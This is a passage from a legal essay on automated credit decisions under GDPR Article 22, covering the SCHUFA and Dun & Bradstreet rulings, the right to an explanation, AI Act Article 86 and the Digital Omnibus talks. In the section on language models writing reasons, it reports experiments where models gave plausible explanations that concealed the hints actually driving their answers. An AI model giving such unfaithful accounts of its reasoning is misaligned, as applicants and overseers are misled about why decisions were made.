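Paragraph 37a also leaves the meaning of "draws strongly" uncertain. Germany may use it only to create exceptions to Article 22, because member states cannot add general conditions for processing data. If a lender does not rely strongly on a score, the calculation is outside Article 22 and the ban on using someone's address does not directly apply. A bureau could defend an address-based score by arguing that lenders give it little weight.

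Germany's data protection authorities tried to limit this defence a few days after the rule took effect. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), they pointed out that scoring outside Article 22 still needs a legal basis. If a company relies on its legitimate interests, it has to weigh them against those of the person being scored, and should consider the reasons behind the list of banned data. A bureau that uses addresses would therefore have to justify doing so whether or not the score serves an automated decision, though a court might accept a justification that paragraph 37a would exclude.

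### Which effects are serious enough

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or duties, for example by ending a contract or denying a benefit that the law grants. Refusing a loan usually does neither, because hardly anyone has a right to one. OQ's case therefore depended on the words "similarly significantly affects". The Court of Justice dealt with them briefly, because a low score almost always led to a refusal.

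Under the 2018 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, a decision may be serious enough if it can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if its impact is prolonged or permanent, or if it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The Nuremberg court used a narrower test, considering whether the matter concerned an area relevant to the person's life and whether the service was unavailable on the market even on clearly worse terms.

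The two approaches can lead to different results when little money is at stake. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract worth ten euros a month, or 240 euros over two years, after an automated credit check. If she could have bought a more expensive prepaid card elsewhere, the Nuremberg test would probably exclude her case. The Court of Justice ruled on the case in February 2025, but the dispute was about the explanation she could demand, so the ruling is only indirect evidence that a refusal of this size counts.

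The Nuremberg test also underestimates the effect of shared scores. Suppose ten banks each refuse 20 percent of applicants. If they judged people independently, about one applicant in ten million would receive ten refusals. If they all used the same score and cut-off, one in five would. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). A court that looks only at one bank's refusal may conclude that the applicant can go elsewhere, even though the other banks would see the same score. This is a good reason to examine the effects of the score itself, as the Court of Justice did.

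### Advertising, prices, pay and accounts

Under the 2018 guidelines, most targeted advertising falls outside Article 22, because being shown an advertisement for shoes, for example, is not a serious effect even if software chose the viewer. The exception is advertising that exploits a known weakness, such as repeatedly showing high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. The same advertisement can therefore be harmless to one viewer and seriously affect another, and the advertiser may not know whom it will seriously affect. A person who never sees an advertisement for a job or a flat has an even harder case to make, because she does not know what she missed.

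An individual price can count if it is so high that it effectively excludes someone. A merely unfavourable price is less clearly covered. On a loan of 10,000 euros over five years, raising the interest rate from 6 to 11 percent increases the monthly payment from 193 to 217 euros, or about 1,450 euros in total. Someone with a good salary could still take the loan, but an applicant with only 200 euros a month to spare could not. The test therefore depends on the applicant's budget, which a lender knows and an online shop usually does not.

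The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgments on Uber and Ola are the best evidence on pay. The court counted the assignment of rides as automated decisions, so it must have considered the effects serious enough. A single ride is worth very little, but if software gives a driver who earns 600 euros a week 5 percent less work, he loses 30 euros a week, or about 1,560 euros a year. The ruling makes sense only if the effects of many small decisions can be added up. Article 22 uses the singular "decision", but nothing in its wording prevents this.

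The effect of closing an account is easier to classify if the user's income depends on it. When Uber closed drivers' accounts, it ended a working relationship, which is close to a legal effect even if the driver can find other work. A social media account can matter in the same way. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had made an automated decision when it restricted the reach of an account that Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, used professionally. The same restriction would affect the owner of an account with no followers much less, even if the software and rule were identical.

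### Who decides when the scorer is a language model

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* concludes from the SCHUFA ruling that any service provider could fall under Article 22 if its customers rely strongly on its automated output when they make, perform or end contracts with individuals. Boardman and Lölfing think predictions of sweeping consequences for AI suppliers are overstated, because the provider's output has to strongly influence the decision and significantly affect people.

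In Case D, where a language model writes a page recommending refusal, the output would often carry enough weight to count as a decision. A recommendation is closer to a decision than a probability is. If the officer signs nearly every recommendation, the court's reasoning applies even though the model never produces a number.

It is less clear whose decision the page is. SCHUFA was a controller. It collected data about OQ, chose how to evaluate it and sold the result. In its question to the Court of Justice, the Wiesbaden court described one controller sending a score to another. Many software companies are instead processors, the GDPR's term for companies that handle personal data on another organisation's behalf and instructions. The organisation that gives the instructions remains responsible as controller.

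| Company | Its part in Case D | Likely position under the SCHUFA reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains a general model that the bank runs on its own computers | Does not decide, because it never handles the applicant's file |
| Software vendor | Runs the model on the bank's instructions | Probably does not decide, because it acts for the bank |
| Assessment service | Keeps its own records on applicants and sells recommendations | Decides if the bank relies strongly on them |
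| Bank | Sets the credit policy and sends the refusal | Decides if the page largely determines the outcome |

Small changes to the product can alter these positions. A vendor that starts combining applicants' files from several banks to improve its recommendations is choosing its own purposes, and begins to resemble SCHUFA. Its position depends on who actually makes those choices, whatever label its contract uses.

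The argument from the gap in protection does not apply well to the developer. SCHUFA had a formula and refused to reveal it. The developer of a language model may be unable to say why the model recommended refusing this applicant, so calling the developer a decision-maker would give her another company to sue but no explanation. It would also make the developer responsible for a credit policy that the bank wrote. In Case D, the bank is the better target because it chose to use a system it could not explain.

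In Case E, the bank is the controller, so the main problem is finding the decision among the software agent's steps. The court's refusal to treat the score as merely preparatory helps the applicant. If 95 of every 100 people who cannot supply the requested document never get a loan, the request has the same role as a low SCHUFA score, and a court could treat it as the decision. Offering an unaffordable rate could also be a decision.

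But the evidence that satisfied the Bundesgerichtshof would be harder to find in Case E. The applicant never receives a refusal, so she has no refusal date to compare with the date of the score. She would have to reconstruct the process from her emails, and she may believe she failed to reply in time.

The SCHUFA reasoning may also not cover decisions that draw on several suppliers. Suppose a bank buys assessments from five companies and gives each the same weight. A poor assessment from one company would not lead to refusal in almost all cases, so none of the five takes a decision. The bank still takes one if its software refuses the applicant automatically, but it may be unable to explain any of the assessments. Buying more scores therefore recreates the gap from OQ's case.

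### Whether the effects test aged better

There is a good argument that the effects test has aged better than the other phrases in Article 22, because it concerns the person and not the machine. The effect on the applicant, taken by itself, is the same in all of Cases A to E. The word "solely" separates Case B from a careful version of Case C, and a profile requirement can exclude part of Case E. A bank can adjust its process to escape either phrase, but the refusal affects the applicant just as much.

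The effects test avoids questions about the machine only when the court starts from the final decision, such as a lender's refusal. The effect of a credit score depends on what the lender does with it, so the Court of Justice had to ask how strongly lenders rely on scores before it could say that OQ's score affected her. That question about process caused most of the later litigation in Germany.

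The requirement of a serious effect is also less clear than its wide reach suggests. The law firm Härting criticised the Advocate General for dealing with the extremely complex question of significant effects in two paragraphs. It accepted that refusing credit is serious, but doubted that this settles the many other situations in which companies use scores. A company that sets prices for a million customers cannot easily tell in advance which of them will be seriously affected, so a rule that applies only to those customers is difficult to follow even for a company that wants to comply.

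The phrase may have a good reputation partly because it has rarely been tested. In the Austrian job-seeker case the argument was mainly about the adviser, and in the German SCHUFA cases it was mainly about the lender's reliance on the score. Courts that reject a claim on those grounds do not have to decide how serious the effect was. If "solely" became easier to satisfy, companies would have more reason to dispute the effects, and the phrase might look less durable.

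Article 22 can also miss harm that is spread across many people. If a pricing model overcharges a million customers by two euros each, the company gains two million euros, but no customer has suffered anything comparable to a refused loan. The Amsterdam judgments suggest that courts can add up small effects on one driver, but Article 22 gives them no obvious way to add up small effects on different people.

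## What "the logic involved" means when the logic is learned

An applicant who can show that her application was refused automatically, and that the refusal was serious enough for Article 22, still does not know why it happened. The GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that suits a learned model less well than a points table, which a bank can print.

### From "reasoning" to "meaningful information"

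The French legislators of 1977 assumed that a program contained reasoning. Article 3 of their bill, in the text before the Sénat, gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

Article 12 of the EU's data protection directive (European Union, 1995) gave people, on request, "knowledge of the logic involved" in the automatic processing of their data, at least for automated decisions. A recital added that this right must not harm trade secrets, but that a company could not cite trade secrets to refuse all information. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) inferred from the article that an organisation must understand the steps in its processing, since it cannot otherwise explain them, and must document at least which categories of data it uses and what part each one plays.

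The GDPR replaced "knowledge" with "meaningful information" and added a duty to disclose the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller must now volunteer this information when it collects the data or obtains them from someone else. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information at any time. The UK kept "meaningful information" in its version of Article 15 (*Rights of the data subject*) when it rewrote its rules on automated decisions.

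In Case A, the bank could meet any of these duties by giving the applicant one sheet of paper, the 1978 points table with her answers circled. She would see how the system works and that it refused her because she had 55 points and needed 60.

Companies rarely had to disclose both the factors they used and the weight of each. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) compared how countries applied the 1995 Data Protection Directive. French and British law required companies to name the factors they considered, but not their exact weights. In 2014, Germany's federal court let the credit agency SCHUFA keep its weights, statistical values and comparison groups secret. Austrian decisions were inconsistent, though one held that the logic included the weights, subject to trade secret protection. Applicants therefore often could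 not get the full logic, long before machine learning made it hard to describe.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, predicted that the GDPR would let anyone ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision about them. They based this on the duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved, read together with Article 22's safeguards. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that a person could tell which inputs counted most. They considered linear models easy to interpret, but asked what hope there was of explaining the weights of a complex neural network.

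Wachter and colleagues replied that the GDPR contained no right to the reasons for an individual decision. In their view, it required only a general account of how a system works, which they called a "right to be informed".

Their best evidence was Article 22 itself, whose list of safeguards leaves out the explanation. It appears only in recital 71, and the Court of Justice had held earlier that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. The drafting history also suggested that the omission was deliberate, because Parliament's draft had put the explanation in the article and the negotiators moved it to the recital.

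They then turned to the information duties. A company has to give notice under Articles 13 and 14 before any decision exists, so it can describe only the system. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which sounds like a forecast.

This last step is the weakest, because an applicant can make an Article 15 request after the bank has refused her, when there is a decision to explain. The same words can require more then, just as "tell me the fare" has a different answer before and after a taxi ride.

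In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles argued that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation, whether or not it is called that. The information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who is presumably not an engineer, and the test is whether it lets her do something, such as contest the decision. They accepted that recital 71 is not enforceable but thought it should guide the reading of the articles. They also accepted that organisations may not use a technology that cannot provide an explanation the law requires.

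Others remained doubtful. According to *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), the article and the recital together are a "strange mishmash of texts" that cannot firmly establish such a right, and national courts might disagree. Castets-Renard also denied that the GDPR gave people a right to an individual explanation. She added that human intervention might not fill the gap, since a reviewer may not understand a process that uses other companies' data or pre-trained models.

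The two sides were closer on simple systems than the titles of their papers suggest. Wachter and colleagues agreed that if a linear model is fully disclosed, people can work out individual decisions from its general description. The disagreement mattered most for models whose general description explains almost nothing about the decision on any one applicant.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case of CK and the phone contract at 10 euros a month. The company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria carried out the automated credit check.

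CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain its logic. The company appealed, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

That ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had complied, although the company had given CK no new information. CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert said the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company should also list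 the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Vienna court had reason to want a check because CK had been told that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had found her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, so that she can understand which of her data the company used and how. The company must do this even if the calculation is complex. The Court did not require everything on the expert's list, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

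The court looked first at the word "meaningful", which has different shades in different languages, such as useful, relevant, important and intelligible. It decided that the information must be all of these. It then considered the purpose of the provision, reasoning that people cannot properly use their right to contest automated decisions if they do not understand the reasons for them. Recital 71 supported this reading. The court concluded that Article 15 gives a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result.

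Wachter and colleagues had argued that a recital cannot add a safeguard to Article 22's clear list. The court's approach avoids this objection, their strongest, because it uses the recital for its proper purpose, to interpret the much vaguer phrase in Article 15.

The court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the actual assessment differed from the one CK had received, the company would have to explain the difference.

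A company can no longer decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that a country cannot fix the outcome of that weighing in advance.

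CK's case illustrates a weakness in the judgment. A concise explanation is easier to use than a formula but harder to check. The first explanation CK received was short and easy to understand, but apparently wrong. She can check that the company holds the right data about her, since Article 15 gives her access to them, but she cannot check that it processed them as it described. An authority can check the processing, because the GDPR lets it demand any information it needs. Two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the right to information in credit scoring.

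This reading may extend to other laws. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that EU consumer credit law uses similar language, and treats the GDPR as an important guide to what lenders must explain under that law. South Africa's section 71 raises the same question because it requires disclosure of the underlying logic.

### One refusal explained in two ways

Suppose the credit bureau in Case B uses a regression with four variables. The total is

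z = 1.0 + 0.1 × (years in current job) − 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.04 × (percentage of income spent on debts) + 0.2 × (savings, in months of income).

The applicant has been in her job for two years, has missed two payments, spends 30 percent of her income on debts and has savings worth one month's income. Her total is 1.0 + 0.2 − 1.6 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −1.4, which gives an estimated chance of repayment of about 20 percent. The bank requires 50 percent, which corresponds to a total of 0.

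One way to explain the refusal is to use the weights. A weight means little without a comparison, so the table compares her with the average approved applicant, whose total is 1.4. The last column shows how much each fact would have to change, with the others fixed, for her total to reach 0.

| Fact | Applicant | Average approved applicant | Effect on her total | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
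| Years in current job | 2 | 6 | −0.4 | 14 more years |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −1.6 | Two fewer |
| Income spent on debts | 30% | 20% | −0.4 | Not enough even at 0% |
| Savings | 1 month | 3 months | −0.4 | 7 more months |

The missed payments account for 1.6 of the 2.8 points (57 percent) between her and the average approved applicant. Even here, the result depends on the comparison, because her two missed payments would count in her favour if the bureau compared her with refused applicants who had missed three on average.

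The other way is to find the smallest change that would reverse the outcome. Without the two missed payments, her total would have been 0.2 and her chance 55 percent, and the bank would have approved the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explanations of this kind, which don't reveal the model. They considered how such explanations help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time.

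Which change is "smallest" depends on a scale that somebody has to choose. Two missed payments and seven months of savings are in different units, and the regression doesn't determine which is the bigger change. A mixed change also works, since one fewer missed payment and debts at 15 percent of income would bring her exactly to the cut-off.

A counterfactual is also not advice. If the applicant spent her savings on cutting her debt share from 30 to 25 percent, she would gain 0.2 for the lower debts, lose 0.2 for the reduced savings, and be no closer to a loan.

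The counterfactual is more useful for contesting the refusal, because she learns from it that correcting only one missed payment would not be enough. She can see from the weights that arguing about her job would not help. In a regression like this one, the bureau can easily supply both, and they cannot conflict, because each missed payment lowers everyone's total by the same 0.8.

### When the variables interact

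Larger models do more than add, because the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a model gives another applicant a total of 1.0 and subtracts 2.0 only if she has both changed jobs and moved house in the past year. She has done both, so her total is −1.0 and the bank refuses her.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who has changed jobs and moved, when neither change alone would have lowered her score. The bank could truthfully tell her either that she would have got the loan if she had not changed jobs, or that she would have got it if she had not moved. An explanation by weights also has no single answer. If the bank adds the two facts one at a time, it attributes the whole drop in her score to whichever it adds second. Shapley values, a common method, average over the possible orders and so attribute half of the drop to each change. All of these explanations describe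 the model correctly.

A model with 300 variables has 44,850 pairs that could interact in this way, and almost 4.5 million groups of three. Many small changes might therefore reverse a refusal, and the bank can choose which of them to report. Suppose the applicant would have been approved with seven more months of savings, or with a different postcode. The bank will probably mention the savings, because mentioning the postcode might lead her to ask whether the model discriminates against people from her neighbourhood.

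The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" excludes invented reasons but does not settle which of several true ones to give. The court's purpose for the right offers some help, because an explanation has to let the person contest the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on work by Edwards and Veale, similarly argues that an accurate account of what influenced a decision is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object. On this view the bank should prefer to give facts that might be wrong or that it might not be allowed to use, although left to itself it would choose those that are hardest to challenge.

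A regulator could limit the bank's freedom by making it choose its explanation method before anyone complains and report every single fact whose change would have reversed the refusal. It could also run the model on altered copies of the file. The bank can avoid much of the trouble by using a simpler model. Goodman and Flaxman described a trade-off between how rich a model's relationships are and how easily people can interpret it, but the accuracy a lender would lose depends on its data.

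### When a language model writes the reasons

In Case D the applicant receives reasons that are clearly written and specific to her, which looks like what the Court of Justice wanted. But they may not be the reasons that produced the recommendation.

Researchers have tested this by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, added hints about the answer to questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the hint changed the answer, the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about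 39 percent.

Both experiments used quiz questions with planted hints and models that are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to a bank's current system. But the experiments show that a model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer. A bank that copies such a reason into a refusal letter has not explained the principles it actually applied. CK's "equal weighting" was the same problem in a simpler system.

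The bank can test the stated reasons by running the model again, without access to its weights. Suppose it submits the same file 20 times and the model recommends refusal 18 times. If removing a gap in the applicant's employment cuts that to 3, the gap had a strong influence, whether or not the page mentions it. If the page gives her debts as the reason, but the model still recommends refusal 17 times after the bank halves them, that was probably not the real reason.

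It does require the bank to keep the documents, its instructions and the exact version of the model. In Case E, these records let the bank rerun each of the software agent's steps, but not its email exchange with the applicant before it closed her file. If the agent's first message had been different, her reply would have been too.

### France's limit on self-revising algorithms

French law restricts which systems the state may use and requires explanations afterwards. In 2018 parliament amended the 1978 Act to let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone, which the original clause had largely prevented. A group of senators challenged the bill before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution.

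The Council upheld the change in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, relying on the safeguards in the bill. The public body must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. People must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data. The body must also keep enough control over the processing and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them.

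The Council concluded from this last duty that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's supervision and approval.

If the five cases concerned a housing benefit, the points table in Case A would be lawful, and so would a regression that an agency fits once and leaves unchanged, but a model that retrains itself every night on new files would not. The agency could instead retrain the model monthly and have an official approve each version. But if the official only clicks a button, the human review is again a token one, now of the model rather than of individual decisions.

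A large neural network that never changes after training does not revise its rules, so the prohibition does not apply to it, though the duty to explain in detail might. Language models are harder to classify. Their weights usually stay fixed during use, but an agent that saves notes on past cases and consults them in later ones is arguably revising its rules, even without retraining.

The practical effect is hard to measure, and no prominent French judgment appears to have annulled a decision because an algorithm had revised itself. The disclosure duties have more visible consequences. Since July 2020, a decision made by algorithm alone has been void if it does not mention the algorithm. On request, public bodies must also disclose the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, which is more than French companies had to reveal under the 1995 directive.

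Public bodies have mostly kept people involved in their decisions. The French tax authority uses learned models to select files for audit and to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs, but officials follow up the results. Students challenged the secrecy of the ranking tools that universities use with Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. The Constitutional Council ruled in 2020 that the decisions did not rest on algorithms alone, but it still required each institution to publish its criteria afterwards and to say how far it had used algorithms. The 2018 prohibition may have encouraged agencies to use learned models only as advice, though caution and the older French rule could also explain this.

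### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but under different conditions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

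The word "solely" does not appear, so a human decision-maker does not remove the right.

| Case | Explanation under GDPR Article 15 | Explanation under AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A, points table | Yes | Probably not |
| B, bureau's score and cut-off | Yes, including from the bureau if the bank relies strongly on the score | Probably, from the bank |
| C, careful officer with a score | Only if the score is decisive | Yes |
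| D, officer signs a language model's page | Only if the page largely determines the outcome | Yes |
| E, software agent | Yes | Yes |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the Court of Justice has held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives a right to an explanation, Article 86 should matter most in Cases C and D, where the applicant might otherwise spend years proving that the officer's review was a formality.

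An explanation under Article 86 may be less informative than one under Article 15. Article 15 covers the logic by which the company turned the person's data into a result, whereas Article 86 covers the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. In Case C, the bank might write that the score counted heavily, that it was below the usual cut-off and that the officer found no reason to depart from it. This accurately describes the system's role but omits that the applicant's two missed payments produced the score. A court could decide that the missed payments are a main element of the decision, especially if the officer had no other information.

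In Case B the duty falls on the bank, not the bureau that calculated the score. The applicant can ask the bureau under Article 15 only if the bank relied strongly on the score. If it did not, she may learn from the bank that a score played a part in her refusal but never learn what the score was based on.

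## The exceptions, and the move from prohibition to permission

A bank's automated refusal may be lawful even if the applicant proves that Article 22 covers it, because the bank may have relied on one of the three exceptions, for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent. The Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition, so how much automation it stops depends on how broad these exceptions are. The EU is now negotiating over this part of the clause, and the UK has dropped the general prohibition.

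### Contract, law and consent

An authorising law is the safest exception for a bank, if one exists. The law must include measures to protect people. Recital 71 gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible use. Germany's paragraph 37a now authorises both the bureau's score and the bank's refusal in Case B. A bank that runs the same software in a country without such a law has to find another exception.

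A bank can easily ask for consent by adding a box to its application form, but consent must be free. Under the GDPR, consent is of doubtful validity when a company makes it a condition of a contract that does not need the processing. If the bank rejects everyone who leaves the box empty, the consent it gets is probably invalid. The bank could solve this by having an officer decide for applicants who decline, but that would show that people can do the work and make it harder to argue that automation is necessary for everyone else.

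Consent must also be specific and informed. In Case B, the bank can tell the applicant that software will compare her score with a cut-off. In Case E, nobody knows in advance which documents the software agent will request or how it will interpret her answers, so she would be consenting to a process whose steps have not yet been determined.

The contract exception fits the bank better than the credit bureau, which has no contract with the applicant. But Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller" rather than with the controller that makes the decision, so a bureau could argue that the loan agreement between the applicant and the bank is enough. The SCHUFA case did not settle this, because the dispute concerned German law.

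The safeguards tied to the contract and consent exceptions, including human intervention on request, take much less staff time than reviewing every application. A bank that receives 10,000 applications a year and refuses 3,000 would need 2,500 hours to review them all for 15 minutes each. If 5 percent of the refused applicants asked for human review, the bank would need 37.5 hours, and no one would review the other 2,850 refusals.

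### When automation is necessary

The 1995 directive let a company make an automated decision in the course of entering into or performing a contract if it protected the person's interests, even when automation was not necessary for the contract. Section 71 of POPIA still has a similarly loose condition. The European Parliament added "necessary" in 2014 and the GDPR kept it, so legislators evidently thought the prospect of a contract was not enough to justify a lender's automated decision.

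On the strict reading, automation is not necessary if a person could make the decision. The Court of Justice strictly interpreted a similar phrase in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned the GDPR's general rule on using personal data for a contract. It required the processing to be "objectively indispensable" to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. If that standard also applies to Article 22, the bank in Case B fails it, since loan officers decided such applications before there were scores. The bank in Case E fails it too, because an employee can write the emails, set the rate and close the file.

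Some automation is allowed even under this reading. A card company has a second or two to approve a payment at a checkout, and no employee could review it in that time.

On the loose reading, scale and speed are enough. The bank would argue that it could not answer within a minute, or lend at the same price, if an officer read every file. The argument is stronger for small contracts. If an officer's time costs 40 euros an hour, a 15-minute review costs 10 euros, which hardly matters on a loan of 10,000 euros. The same review would take about 4 percent of the revenue from the phone contract that CK was refused, which was worth 240 euros over two years. A lender that earns 1.50 euros on a 50-euro purchase paid in instalments would lose money on every review and probably stop offering the service.

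The loose reading also avoids leaving the exception with almost nothing to cover. A person could decide nearly any loan application, so under a strict reading the exception would rarely apply in lending, where automated refusals are most familiar. Recital 71 uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as its example of a decision that needs an exception.

But scale and speed are partly the bank's own choices. A bank that dismisses its loan officers, or launches an app that brings in ten times as many applications, can truthfully say afterwards that it has nobody to review them. On the loose reading, automation then counts as necessary, even though the bank created the need for it.

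The EU's data protection authorities took a position between the two in their 2018 guidelines. A company has to consider less intrusive methods, and if an effective one exists, automation is not necessary. But the authorities accepted that the volume of cases can make human review impractical. Their example is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for a popular job and uses software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A bank with 10,000 loan applications a year would have difficulty relying on that example, because it receives about 40 each working day, which two officers could handle at 15 minutes per application.

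techUK, the trade association of the British technology industry, listed initial credit eligibility checks as a low-risk use, alongside faster logins and service personalisation. It thought such low-risk uses made up most automated decision-making. Logins and personalisation seldom affect anyone seriously enough to fall under Article 22, so the prohibition hardly hindered them. A credit refusal is a much harder case, because an applicant can be denied a loan without anyone having considered her circumstances.

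### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle the dispute in favour of the loose reading, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The proposal would have replaced the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with permission for companies to base significant decisions solely on automated processing in the same three situations as before. An automated decision could have counted as necessary for a contract even if a person could also have made it.

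The move from prohibition to permission would have mattered less than the new test of necessity. A rule that prohibits something except in three situations covers the same decisions as a rule that allows it only in those three situations. Courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and might have interpreted conditions on a permission more generously. But the change to "necessary" would have had an immediate effect, because the banks in Cases B and E would no longer have had to explain why officers could not decide.

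The Commission's one limit was that a company with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the less intrusive one. In Case E, the bank might therefore have had to compare its agent with a simple scorecard that does not read the applicant's emails, but it would never have had to compare the agent with a loan officer. It could have rejected the scorecard by showing that the agent predicted repayment slightly better.

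EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. It also criticised a change to the right of access under which a company could refuse a request that did not relate exclusively to data protection. A bank might then have declined to explain the logic behind a refusal to an applicant who wanted to sue, because her purpose went beyond data protection.

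In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised serious concerns about parts of the package in a joint opinion, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). They opposed the Commission's new definition of personal data, under which information would not be personal data for a company that could not identify the person. Under that definition, the GDPR, including Article 22, might not have applied to a software vendor that assessed loan files without names, even if its assessment determined the outcome. The GDPR would still have applied to the bank, because it knows who its applicants are.

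Supporters of the Article 22 proposal thought it would provide legal certainty. A lender cannot easily plan a product without knowing whether automation is unlawful because loan officers could make the decisions instead. Research on human oversight also gives supporters some backing. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed fair and biased advice equally often, so requiring a person to decide doesn't guarantee a better decision. But this finding gives the loose reading only limited support, because the same professionals would presumably handle appeals against automated refusals.

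### From the Council's drafts to its mandate

The member states negotiate in the Council of the EU, where the country holding the presidency drafts compromise texts. Cyprus circulated the first, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) concluded that the proposed change to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped, and welcomed this.

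Recital 38 of the text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, a change that Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reported. But the recital restores or keeps part of the Commission's idea. It allows a company to automate a decision that "could also be taken by a human", and advises choosing the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions.

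Some supporters of the reform thought this was too little. In June, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complained that what remained of several reforms had largely moved into recitals and regulators' guidance, which do not bind as a law's articles do.

A recital could still have a considerable effect on how Article 22 is interpreted. The Court of Justice used recital 71 to interpret the vague phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", and "necessary" is also vague. But opponents could object that a recital added in an amending law cannot change the meaning of a word that legislators adopted in 2016 and then left unchanged. A bank and a data protection authority could then each cite an official text for its view, which would fall well short of the legal certainty the Commission promised.

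By June, Denmark was worried that so many changes had left little simplification, according to the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, and the presidency took the package off the ambassadors' agenda at the end of the month. The Czech industry association AAVIT and DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies across Europe, both welcomed the delay (AAVIT, *Digital Omnibus*), so the companies that wanted reform did not necessarily want this version of it.

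Ireland took over the presidency in July. Ambassadors discussed its compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October (Rijo 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. The main disputes concerned cookies, trade secrets and the use of personal data to train AI, and Article 22 attracted little attention. If the mandate keeps the May recital and leaves the article's text unchanged, banks will have an argument for the loose reading but not the clear permission that the Commission proposed.

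Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should adopt its position in February 2027. Only after that can it negotiate a final text with the Council. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that the privacy group noyb rated 248 of those from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy. Liberties, a civil liberties network, was surprised that the Council was defending core protections while Parliament might reduce them. The Council's mandate is only its opening position, so the Commission's version of Article 22 could return.

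### What the UK now allows

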